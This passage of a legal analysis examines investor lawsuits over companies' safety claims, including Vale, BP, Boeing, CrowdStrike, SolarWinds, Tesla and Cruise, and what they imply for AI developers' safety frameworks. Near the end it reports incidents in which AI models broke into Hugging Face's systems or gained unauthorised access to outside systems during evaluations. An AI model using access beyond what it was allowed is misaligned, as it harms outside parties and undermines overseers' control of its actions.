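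The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Sues Vale for False Claims Tied to Fatal Dam Collapse* (2022). In January 2019 its Brumadinho dam collapsed and killed 270 people. Engineers have international standards for dams, and the SEC alleged that Vale knew this dam did not meet them. Those standards gave a court a way to check a claim that otherwise sounds like a boast. The SEC also alleged that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to obtain declarations that its dams were stable, according to a record of the case at NYU School of Law. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in March 2023.

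Vale's investors brought their own suit in New York over the safety of the dams and the rigour of Vale's risk management, according to Kaplan Fox, a law firm on the investors' side. The suit survived a motion to dismiss, and the court certified a class. Vale then used an expert report to argue that its securities had traded in inefficient markets, which would have undermined the presumption that investors relied on the market price. Perera (2026) reported in *Mining Co. Can't Decertify Class In Dam Collapse Suit* that on 10 March 2026 the judge found this unconvincing and kept the class certified.

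Investors had already sued Vale over the 2015 collapse of the Fundão dam, which one of its joint ventures operated. They challenged Vale's statements about risk plans, policies and procedures, and a judge let most of the case proceed in March 2017, according to *In re Vale S.A. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz. Vale settled that case for $25 million.

### BP's safety reforms

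The investor lawsuit against BP is the best precedent for a case about a company that promised to reform and then described its progress. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, recommended changes to BP's process safety, the work of preventing fires, explosions and leaks. Over the next few years BP told investors that it was carrying out the recommendations and introducing a company-wide safety system. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a large oil spill. Investors sued, alleging among other things that the new safety system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon.

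In February 2012 Judge Keith Ellison, in Texas, dismissed some of the investors' allegations against BP and let many others proceed, according to The D&O Diary (2012), a blog on directors' liability. The claims that proceeded included those about BP's plans for exploration and spill response, and about how many barrels of oil it could recover each day after a spill. He dismissed claims based on general statements about BP's "commitment to safety" and "safety culture". The Race to the Bottom, a corporate law blog, explains that the judge found a strong inference of scienter for only two of the executives the investors had sued. One was the chief executive, Tony Hayward, who had accepted responsibility for process safety and talked publicly about measurable improvements. An AI lab leader who personally vouches for a safety programme takes on the same legal risk.

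However, the investors who bought before the explosion could not sue as a class. They argued that BP had hidden how likely a disaster was, and they sought to recover what they lost when it happened. But some of them might have bought the shares even if BP had told them the true risk. Ellison refused to certify this class because its damages model could not separate those investors from the rest, and the federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, agreed in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015). Investors could still sue BP individually, and some large funds did.

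The class that Ellison did certify covered investors who bought after the explosion, while BP was understating how fast oil was leaking. BP settled with them for $175 million, and the final judgment came in February 2017, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. So the class settlement compensated investors for false statements about the size of the spill, not for BP's statements about its safety reforms.

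AI investors could face the same problem. Anthropic has warned its investors about catastrophic AI incidents, and people bought the shares anyway. If the company turned out to have understated the risk somewhat, many buyers would struggle to show that a more candid estimate would have stopped them from buying.

### Generic assurances

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of an investor suit over general assurances about legal compliance. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and its code of ethics stressed the importance of employees following the law. Meanwhile, regulators were sending it notices about violations in its Medicare business, and in January 2016 the government stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers because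 of widespread failures. The court called the case a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and considered the statements too generic for anyone to rely on.

The same court had ruled for investors five years earlier in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar*. JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, had described its pollution equipment and the teams that monitored it around the clock, but allegedly did not disclose that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. In *Singh* the court distinguished the two cases by how much detail the companies had given. An AI developer that wrote "we have policies to manage catastrophic risks" would be close to Cigna's position, while one that described a red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) working on every release would be closer to JinkoSolar's.

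Two courts disagreed about very similar statements by the railway company Norfolk Southern. In February 2023 one of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, while carrying hazardous materials. Investors allege that the company had been cutting staff, training and maintenance to save money, and had run much longer trains. Investors who had bought its notes, a form of debt, sued in New York under Section 11 and lost, even though Section 11 doesn't require scienter.

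The Norfolk Southern noteholders lost their appeal in February 2026 before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp* (2026). They had challenged seven statements, and the court rejected four of them as puffery, including "Safety is a way of life at Norfolk Southern". The allegation that the company was making its operations less safe at the time didn't change this, because even a knowingly false statement can be too general for an investor to rely on. The noteholders also argued that safety statements by a company carrying dangerous chemicals deserve a stricter standard, but the court said they had confused the importance of the subject with the importance of the statement.

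The claims over Norfolk Southern's more specific statements failed because the complaint did not show that the statements were false. The company had told investors that its board had a safety committee and that employees received hands-on and simulation training. The noteholders alleged that the six-week training programme was a "cram course", but not that it lacked hands-on work or simulations, or that the committee didn't exist. The same reasoning would protect an AI developer that accurately announced a safety committee and a testing team, even if both were ineffective.

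Shareholders sued in Georgia under Rule 10b-5 over similar conduct, and in March 2025 Judge Steven Grimberg denied Norfolk Southern's motion to dismiss in full. According to Kessler Topaz, which represents the shareholders, the company had often claimed to be cutting costs "without sacrificing safety". This claim is more specific than "safety is a way of life" because it describes the effect of a particular programme. The judge also gave weight to the subject of the statements, and Robbins Geller's *Investors' Suit Against Norfolk Southern Presses Ahead* quotes his opinion on the "heightened importance of safety" to investors in a company whose industry is "fraught with danger". Bloomberg Law's *Norfolk Must Battle Lawsuit After Ohio Derailment Stock Fall* (2025) reported that he also found sufficient allegations that executives knew they were misleading investors or recklessly ignored the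 possibility. According to Kessler Topaz's *Norfolk Southern Corporation*, the shareholders asked the court to certify a class in February 2026 and the request is pending.

These two rulings are hard to fully reconcile. The New York ruling came from a higher court, but it was a summary order, which does not set a precedent. New York appeals rulings also do not bind judges in Georgia. Investors in an AI developer would cite the Georgia opinion, and could add that the developer's own warnings about catastrophe show how dangerous its industry is. I still expect most judges to dismiss a claim based on a bare slogan, because courts have often done so.

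### Boeing after the crashes and the door plug

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The next month Boeing issued a press release assuring passengers that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing had begun redesigning it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle with the SEC, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and no judge had to decide whether Boeing's statement, which sounds like puffery, was too vague to create liability.

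Investors filed a separate class action in Chicago over what Boeing had told them about the plane, and in August 2022 a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed.

Investors sued Boeing again in January 2024, after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in flight that month. They allege that after the two crashes Boeing kept assuring them it was putting safety first, while it actually favoured faster production. In March 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, certified a class of people who had bought shares from January 2021 to January 2024. Boeing challenged the certification in the Fourth Circuit. That dispute is about whether the investors can sue as a group, so it doesn't settle whether Boeing's assurances were false.

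### CrowdStrike's testing

At first glance, the CrowdStrike case closely resembles one against an AI developer that skipped a test. CrowdStrike sells security software that updates itself on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, stopping work at airlines, hospitals and police departments. Its shares fell nearly 32% in eleven days. The company had talked about its testing for years, but an executive allegedly told Congress that it had not tested updates of this kind in a realistic environment or released them in phases.

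New York State's pension fund sued CrowdStrike on behalf of investors, challenging fifteen statements. Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case in January 2026 (*In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*). He found only two of the fifteen statements plausibly misleading, and neither was directly about testing.

Claims based on several of CrowdStrike's statements failed because the investors had taken the statements out of context. When chief executive George Kurtz said "We test more than anyone else", he was talking about outside tests of how well the product stopped hackers. The company's reference to a "quality assurance team" came from a passage about making its products accessible to people with disabilities, and the judge called the investors' use of it "borderline sanctionable".

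Investors unsuccessfully challenged a sentence in a CrowdStrike engineer's 2021 blog post: "we always do canary deployments of new services". A canary deployment sends a change to a few machines first, so that faults show up before the change reaches everyone. The sentence was specific and described current practice, and CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to every customer at once. But the post was about a technical method of converting data, and CrowdStrike had emphasised in its annual reports that its protection reached all customers in real time. The judge thought no reasonable investor would trust an obscure blog post over those reports, or assume that a routine update was a "new service".

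CrowdStrike's annual reports also contained the sentence "Our technical staff monitors and tests our software on a regular basis." The judge found it much more plausible that investors would understand that the rapid updates were exempt from normal testing, since speed was the updates' selling point. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because an investor could easily know that updates were automatic and still assume that CrowdStrike tested them, and a court deciding a motion to dismiss is supposed to draw reasonable inferences in the investors' favour.

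The two statements that survived this stage were about government security standards. CrowdStrike said that it met the "stringent requirements" of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, but did not say that it was authorised only at the moderate level. The judge said it was a close call but accepted that investors might assume the company met the high-level requirements. He also thought the standards might require a separate quality assurance team, which CrowdStrike allegedly lacked.

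The investors still had to show scienter, and they failed. A former employee had sent Kurtz and the company's president, Michael Sentonas, a video warning them about understaffing, but it did not mention the testing of these updates. The investors could not show that either executive had written or approved the two statements. They offered no convincing motive and did not allege that the executives had sold shares. Apologies after the outage did not help their case, because admitting a mistake in hindsight doesn't show what someone knew beforehand. The judge thought it more likely that CrowdStrike had treated the updates differently because it wanted them to be fast. He gave the investors a chance to amend the complaint, but they declined in Bernstein Litowitz's *Lead Plaintiff's Notice of Intention Not to Amend Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), and the case ended without a settlement.

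AI developers also release small changes to existing models much more often than they release new models. A developer that skipped tests on such a change could use CrowdStrike's argument, especially if it had told investors that it updates its models continuously. Its investors would want an internal message showing that a named executive knew the company's testing statement covered the change.

### SolarWinds' security statement

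The SolarWinds case is the closest match to a case about a safety promise on an AI developer's website. SolarWinds sells software that businesses and governments use to manage their networks. Hackers linked to the Russian government hid malicious code in updates to that software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded the updates before the company disclosed the attack in December 2020.

SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website since 2017 to answer customers' questions. It described the company's practices in some detail, including strong passwords and limits on which employees could reach sensitive systems, but the password to one of the company's servers was "solarwinds123". The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, relying heavily on the defendants' own documents. In one internal presentation, Brown described access to critical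 systems as "inappropriate", and in another he warned that the company's security left important assets "in a very vulnerable state".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed. SolarWinds had argued that the statement was meant for customers, but the judge answered that it was on a public website and so was part of the information available to investors too. Treating it that way also made commercial sense, because a company that sells software to security-conscious customers depends on their trust. McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* quotes his conclusion that the company "fell way short of even basic requirements" of cybersecurity.

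Most of the SEC's case failed, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) sets out. The failed claims fell into several groups:

- **Press releases, blog posts and podcasts.** SolarWinds had made general remarks about its commitment to security, which the judge thought too vague to mislead investors.
- **Risk warnings before the attack.** The SEC called these generic, but the judge found that they described the danger of a cyberattack starkly enough.
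- **The first announcement of the attack.** The SEC said that SolarWinds should have mentioned two earlier incidents at customers. The judge considered the announcement adequate for a company that was still investigating and had only just learned of the attack.
- **Internal controls.** The SEC argued that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls. The judge held that this law covers financial accounting, which does not include passwords. He also rejected a claim about the company's procedures for deciding what to disclose.

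Because the accounting claim failed, the SEC would have to identify a false statement to sue a listed AI developer over badly protected model weights. If the claim had succeeded, the SEC could have used the same law to sue over the poor protection alone.

The SEC never had to prove its surviving claim. The two sides told the judge on 2 July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle, but they did not complete the settlement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, meaning it cannot sue again over the same conduct. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and, in the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), gave up any claim for their legal costs. The agency attributed the decision to its "discretion" in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) and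 said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Investors can still cite Engelmayer's ruling, though it does not bind other judges.

Investors had already done better against SolarWinds than the SEC did. In March 2022, Judge Pitman, who later dismissed the CrowdStrike case, ruled that most of the claims in their Texas class action could proceed, including those over the Security Statement. SolarWinds settled for $26 million. Pitman explained in his CrowdStrike opinion how the two cases differed. The SolarWinds investors alleged that executives had reviewed and approved the Security Statement. An executive's photograph appeared with it, and he often gave interviews about the company's security. The CrowdStrike investors had not connected Kurtz or Sentonas to the web pages.

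Many AI developers name the people who run their safety programmes, so their safety statements look more like SolarWinds' Security Statement than CrowdStrike's blog post.

### How well specificity predicts the result

Investors did best when a company made a specific claim about its current practice and internal evidence contradicted it. The table shows how the main statements fit that pattern. The column on contradictory evidence lists the plaintiffs' allegations, most of which no court has found to be true or false.

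| Statement | Specific | Current or past practice | Contradicted by internal evidence | Survived dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massey: falling injury rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BP: progress on safety reforms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no class for early buyers |
| BP: "commitment to safety" | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| SolarWinds: password and access rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
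| Norfolk Southern: "without sacrificing safety" | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norfolk Southern: "a way of life" (noteholders) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Norfolk Southern: safety committee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cigna: policies for legal compliance | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| CrowdStrike: canary deployments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike: federal security standards | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No, for lack of scienter |

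Courts seem to consider first whether a statement is specific enough. In the Second Circuit's view, even a knowing lie can be too general to support a claim, so a damning internal memo does little for investors if it contradicts only a slogan. Once a statement is specific enough, the memo becomes crucial for showing both that the statement was false and that executives knew it. Prominence matters as well, since the claim over CrowdStrike's canary sentence failed even though the sentence was specific enough. Investors have a much stronger case over a sentence in a safety framework that the chief executive promotes than over the same sentence in an engineer's blog post.

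An older case against BP fits this pattern less well. After oil leaked from BP's Alaskan pipelines in 2006, investors challenged several of its statements. According to Crowell's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*, the Ninth Circuit accepted claims over BP's stated belief that it complied with environmental law in all material respects, and over its "environmental best practices". It rejected the claim over the chief executive's reference to "world class corrosion monitoring and leak detection systems", even though that statement named the systems concerned. BP's compliance statement was hardly more detailed than Cigna's, but it asserted that BP was actually complying, not just that it had policies for doing so. The difference could matter for California's AI developers, whose cases would often go to the Ninth Circuit. Saying "we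 comply with our safety framework" would be riskier for them than saying "we have a safety framework".

Claims over what companies said after an accident have also done unusually well. BP's class settlement was over its statements about the size of the spill, and the SEC's case against Boeing centred on what the company said after the first crash. Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* describes a 2022 ruling about a 2018 fire at a mine owned by Peabody Energy, a coal company. A federal judge in New York let investors sue over what Peabody had said about the fire, but dismissed their claims over its general safety statements and its plans for reopening the mine.

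After an accident, a company has to talk about a specific event, and its executives are usually receiving detailed reports about it. This makes it easier for investors to prove that a statement was false and that someone senior knew it was. If an AI model causes serious harm, the developer's first public account of it could expose the company to more liability than anything in its safety framework.

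## Investor suits over what companies said about their AI

Investors already sue companies over AI fairly often, but usually for overstating how much money it would make. The suits most closely related to safety involve self-driving vehicles and a weapons scanner. In those cases, judges had to decide how investors would have understood phrases such as "safer" and "fully driverless". AI developers use similar language to describe their models.

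### How many suits there are

The number of AI-related suits depends on who is counting. The table gives the yearly totals from two consultancies, Cornerstone Research and CRA.

| Year filed | Cornerstone Research | CRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 5 | not covered |
| 2021 | 8 | 14 |
| 2022 | 6 | 13 |
| 2023 | 7 | 9 |
| 2024 | 15 | 23 |
| 2025 | 16 | 21 |
| 2026 | 15 (January to June) | 7 (January to March) |

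Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts a suit if the allegations relate to AI or its risks and the company develops AI models, makes products used in AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business. The count includes suits about machine learning and self-driving cars. For CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), researchers searched court dockets for terms such as "neural network", read the complaints and kept those that made at least one of eight kinds of allegation, leaving out derivative suits.

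Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, used a narrower definition and found 51 suits from 2020 to 2025. They counted a suit only if it alleged that a company had exaggerated its AI's capabilities, that it had not disclosed AI risks or limits, or that an algorithm had failed. They excluded a suit against Sema4, a health-testing company, that CRA included. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) gives a fourth count, with 17 suits in 2025 and 18 in the first half of 2026, but NERA's summary does not define "AI-related".

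Both consultancies in the table found that filings at least doubled in 2024 and then stayed high. Lawyers may be reading AI claims more closely, or more companies may be making them. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) concludes that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What investors complain about

Of CRA's 87 suits, 67 included a claim about demand for AI products or the money they would bring in. AI washing, which means false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do, was alleged in 37. Another 25 suits alleged that a company had hidden its AI's limits or failures, and 24 objected to a company's risk warnings, though many suits combined several of these complaints. AI washing was the most common allegation in Shah and colleagues' 51 suits, appearing in 33, but they had no separate category for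 exaggerated sales.

Only seven of CRA's suits involved false claims about tests or outside validation. This category is closest to a broken safety promise, since a developer that misreports a safety test is also misreporting validation.

The newest suits have even less to do with physical safety. Of the 15 suits Cornerstone counted in the first half of 2026, seven were about AI development, five were about data centres and none were about self-driving vehicles.

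### How the suits end

By the end of 2025, judges had dismissed about 14 of the 36 AI suits that Cornerstone Research counted from 2021 to 2024. Companies had settled eight, and the other 14 were continuing. The table compares these 36 suits with other securities class actions, using percentages from Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings* for 2025. The numbers of AI suits in brackets are calculated from those percentages.

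| Year filed | AI suits dismissed | Other suits dismissed | AI suits settled | Other suits settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 38% (3 of 8) | 56% | 50% (4 of 8) | 37% |
| 2022 | 33% (2 of 6) | 51% | 33% (2 of 6) | 25% |
| 2023 | 57% (4 of 7) | 46% | 14% (1 of 7) | 21% |
| 2024 | 33% (5 of 15) | 36% | 7% (1 of 15) | 6% |

Shikowitz, McCall and Massa, lawyers at a firm that represents investors, wrote in *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026) that AI suits settle more often and fail less often than other suits. Their claim fits the suits from 2021 and 2022 but not those from 2023. There are so few suits that a single ruling can move a year's rate by more than ten percentage points, so I don't think these figures show that AI suits do better or worse than others.

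Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) covers nine rulings on suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the judge dismissed at least part of the case. However, a partial dismissal lets the remaining claims proceed, as happened in two of the cases below.

Settlements in AI suits have mostly been small. Shah and colleagues found eight by the end of January 2026, with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for all securities class actions in recent years. NERA reports that in the first half of 2026, judges dismissed 65 securities class actions of all kinds and companies settled 40, for a median of $18 million. According to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026), a settlement now typically comes 3.7 years after filing, so most of the AI suits filed from 2024 onwards may not end for some time.

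### Tesla's self-driving claims

Tesla's investors lost in the trial court and on appeal, for partly different reasons. They alleged that from 2019 to 2023 Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, misled them about how safe and capable its self-driving technology was and how soon it would work without a driver.

A federal judge in California dismissed the investor suit against Tesla on 30 September 2024. Jacobsen and Liu (2026), in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*, explain that the judge treated launch dates as forward-looking statements, which the safe harbour can protect. The judge treated as puffery Tesla's description of the technology as "superhuman" and its stated wish to "get as close to perfection as possible". But the judge considered some of the safety claims concrete enough to support a suit, including the claim that the technology's safety "bears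 out in the statistics".

The suit failed even on those concrete claims because the investors had no specific facts from the time showing that the cars could not complete a drive without human intervention. A former employee said that people in Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerated, but the judge found this too vague. The judge also held that the investors had not shown scienter.

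The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025 in an unpublished decision, which does not set a precedent. It did not rely on puffery or the safe harbour. In U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the three judges held that the investors had not shown any of the statements to be false or misleading:

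- **Safety.** Tesla told drivers that the technology needed "a fully attentive driver". The court therefore thought Musk had compared a driver who used the technology with one who didn't, and had not claimed that the car drove more safely than a person. Evidence about how often drivers had to intervene did not contradict this.
- **Capability.** Musk said the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives". This did not mean that it was already fully autonomous, because Musk had also said that he still had to intervene.
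- **Timing.** At least four of the eight predictions were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk didn't believe them.

The Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge about scienter. Musk had talked about being deeply involved in the engineering, but the investors could not identify anything he had learned from it that contradicted his statements. He had sold many shares, but only after the bad news came out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. The court also thought fraud was less likely because Tesla had warned that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned.

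This would be a serious obstacle for investors suing an AI developer whose chief executive constantly talks about safety. They would have to show that a particular report or message reached the chief executive and contradicted the executive's statements. The safety ruling would also help a developer that called a model "safer" without saying what it was safer than, since the court may choose the comparison that makes the statement true.

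### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Investors allege that Cruise told the press the car had stopped on impact, without mentioning the dragging. California then suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise halted its operations nationwide. GM's shares fell three times as the news emerged, by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3%.

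GM's investors sued over what the two companies said before and after the crash. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar in Michigan dismissed part of the suit in an opinion that FindLaw published as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

The investors argued that "fully driverless" was false because Cruise's staff often helped the cars remotely. Kumar disagreed, because GM had consistently explained that the phrase meant the car had no safety driver. One executive had described it as "[n]o driver in the car". Cruise had also described its remote operators in a safety report, and California's regulations allowed for them. A reasonable investor who knew all this would not have thought that the cars drove without any human help.

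Cruise's former chief executive, Dan Ammann, had gone further and said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought investors could take this to mean that the cars had no human input at all. GM and Cruise didn't dispute that people helped to operate the cars, so she rejected their argument about this phrase.

Claims over several other statements also survived:

- **"Level 4".** This is a grade of autonomy defined by an engineering society. Kumar allowed the claims over it to proceed against Cruise, its later chief executive Kyle Vogt and its chief operating officer, along with related claims about Cruise's permits.
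- **Readiness for business.** Cruise had said it could earn money from robotaxis without further research. The defendants did not challenge these claims until their reply briefs, which was too late.
- **The crash.** Kumar found it plausible that Cruise and Vogt had intentionally misdirected investors "to cover up the truth", according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025).

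The investors failed in their challenge to the claim that Cruise cars were safer than human drivers. They had described the cars driving erratically but had not shown that people drive any better. An investor challenging an AI developer's claim to be safer than its competitors would need evidence about the competitors too.

Pao, Waxman and Piroli argue in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" conveyed essentially the same idea, and that the claim over the technical term survived because the judge could not easily assess it. That explains part of the result, but GM had also repeatedly told investors what it meant by "fully driverless", which made the phrase much easier to defend. A developer that defines "tested" in its safety framework would get similar protection if it sticks to its definition.

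Kumar reconsidered her ruling in February 2026 and dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, as Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that she did so because neither GM nor its executives had made the statements about Cruise's readiness for business.

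The case against Cruise continues, and the investors asked for class certification at the end of May (Kim, 2026, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*). Certification can be difficult to get. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit reversed the certification of the class suing Boeing over its safety assurances, because the investors had not explained how they would calculate damages. That ruling does not bind a Michigan judge, but Cruise can cite it.

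Cruise's investors had unusually good evidence for their claims about the crash. Cruise had hired a law firm to investigate its response, and the investors say the firm's report found that Vogt knowingly directed the false statements. If an AI developer commissions and publishes a similar investigation after an accident, its investors could get the evidence of scienter they usually lack.

### TuSimple's trucks and Evolv's scanners

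TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, paid $189 million to settle with investors. That was more than 70% of the total paid in the eight settlements that Shah and colleagues found. The investors sued in 2022, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a TuSimple truck had swerved across an Arizona motorway and hit a concrete barrier. They alleged that the company had overstated its commitment to safety and rushed its road tests to beat competitors.

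This is the largest payment in a case about AI safety statements, but the investors also accused TuSimple of hiding its dealings with Hydron, a truck start-up founded by one of TuSimple's founders. The settlement covered both sets of allegations, so it doesn't show how much the safety allegations were worth on their own.

Evolv sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and other buildings. Its investors allege that the scanners missed certain weapons. They also allege that a third party's public report on how well the scanners worked differed from the private version Evolv received, and that Evolv did not disclose its role in shaping the public version.

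The Evolv allegations would easily apply to an AI developer. Developers often hire outside groups to test their models and publish a summary of the results. If a developer persuaded the testers to remove a bad result and presented the summary as independent, investors could compare the versions from before and after the removal. They would only need to prove that the developer had misled them about what the testers found, not that the model was dangerous.

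### Claims about what AI can do

Many suits depend on whether a company was using AI the way it claimed. GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, told investors that it used "complex AI software" in its logistics. According to the investors, it actually relied on manual calculations and about 100 IT employees. A federal judge in New York allowed this claim to proceed in January 2025 but dismissed claims about the marketplace because GigaCloud's descriptions of the technology behind it were "vague corporate-speak".

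GigaCloud's investors had information from nine former employees who had worked directly on the logistics systems. Former employees also helped investors in a Connecticut suit over a health company's data platform by saying that the platform had never existed, according to Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation*.

But quoting former employees is not enough by itself. Investors in GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, quoted three former employees who said its AI performed poorly. None named a feature that fell short, and in August 2025 a California judge dismissed the complaint. GitLab had also begun many of its claims with "we believe" or "we think", which helped the judge treat them as optimism. A former safety researcher could be a valuable witness, but only if the researcher can say which test the developer skipped and who knew about it.

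Innodata's investors have done worse than GigaCloud's so far. Innodata supplies data services to companies that develop AI, and it advertised its own AI expertise. The investors allege that it merely supplied human labour and "did no artificial intelligence itself". A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the suit in April 2026 but allowed the investors to file a new complaint.

Investors in GigaCloud and Innodata made similar accusations, but GigaCloud's challenged a narrow claim about software in one part of the business, while Innodata's challenged the company's general description of itself as an AI business. Narrow claims are usually easier to disprove. The statement "we tested this model for help with biological weapons" is closer to GigaCloud's claim, and "we are a safety-focused company" is closer to Innodata's.

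### Siri and Gemini

The two best-known pending suits are about AI products that arrived late. Apple promoted a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, to sell the iPhone 16. Investors allege that Apple had no working version when it made the promise and was not close to having one. As of late May 2026, both sides had filed their arguments on Apple's motion to dismiss, but the judge had not ruled.

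In October 2026 an investor filed *Stewart v. Alphabet* in a California federal court over the delay to Google's model Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, the investor alleges that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the model seem on track for a successful launch while it was producing "disappointing training results". The case is too new for a ruling.

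Apple and Google can both argue that they were making predictions. That defence worked for Tesla over its Model 3 production target, and for Vicor, a company with an AI-related business, over a customer agreement it said it expected. The investors will answer that they are challenging what the companies said about the present. If Apple had no working version of the new Siri, or Google already had bad training results, those were facts when the companies made their statements. The outcomes may therefore depend on whether the statements described the state of the product or only a launch date.

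The Gemini suit also shows how investor lawsuits could discourage safety work. A developer that delays a model for more testing may see its shares fall, and investors could sue if it had suggested that the launch was on schedule. It could protect itself by announcing the delay promptly and explaining the reason. Securities law allows a company to take longer over safety, but hiding the delay is risky.

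### What a suit over a frontier safety framework would need

None of these suits is based on a frontier safety framework or a promise about catastrophic risk, and neither Cornerstone nor CRA has a category for suits that are. To bring one, investors would realistically need a listed company, a specific statement, evidence from inside the company that contradicts the statement, and a fall in the share price.

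Few developers have offered all of these at once. Anthropic and SpaceX listed only this year, and OpenAI is still private. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for more than a decade, but they earn most of their money from advertising, software and other businesses, so news that one of them had skipped a safety test might barely affect its share price. GM's shares fell by less than 5% after the Cruise crash, and by less than 5% again after Cruise lost its permits.

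Evidence from inside the company is probably the hardest for investors to get. Cars and scanners fail in public, and regulators then collect records about what went wrong. If an AI developer skips a test and the model causes no visible harm, perhaps only a few employees will ever know.

### OpenAI's model breaks into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions this incident and separate ones in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations.

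The incident is serious, but it gives investors only a weak fraud case. OpenAI has no public share price that could fall, and a private investor would have to show that a false statement by OpenAI led them to buy or sell. The break-in alone does not prove that any statement was false. Investors would have a stronger case if OpenAI had made a statement such as "our test systems cannot reach the internet", especially if its engineers had warned an executive that it was untrue.

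Microsoft is publicly traded and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its shareholders might try to sue over OpenAI's statements. But the court in the GM case ruled that GM was not liable for statements by a subsidiary it controlled, and Microsoft is even less likely to be liable for OpenAI's. The shareholders would need a misleading statement by Microsoft itself.

The break-in could become more important if OpenAI lists its shares. If its registration statement warned only that a model "could" gain access to other companies' systems, investors could argue that this had already happened. Investors successfully made the same kind of argument against Alphabet and Facebook in the Ninth Circuit.

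OpenAI would have a decent answer, because OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and newspapers covered it. It might also cite *Smith v. The Gap*, a May 2026 decision in which the Second Circuit rejected the idea that a warning is always misleading if the risk has already occurred in some form. But that case was about unsold clothes, a routine problem for retailers, and the court distinguished such problems from specific events. A model breaking into another company looks much more like a specific event. OpenAI could protect itself most simply by describing the incident in the registration statement.

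### Anthropic's critics

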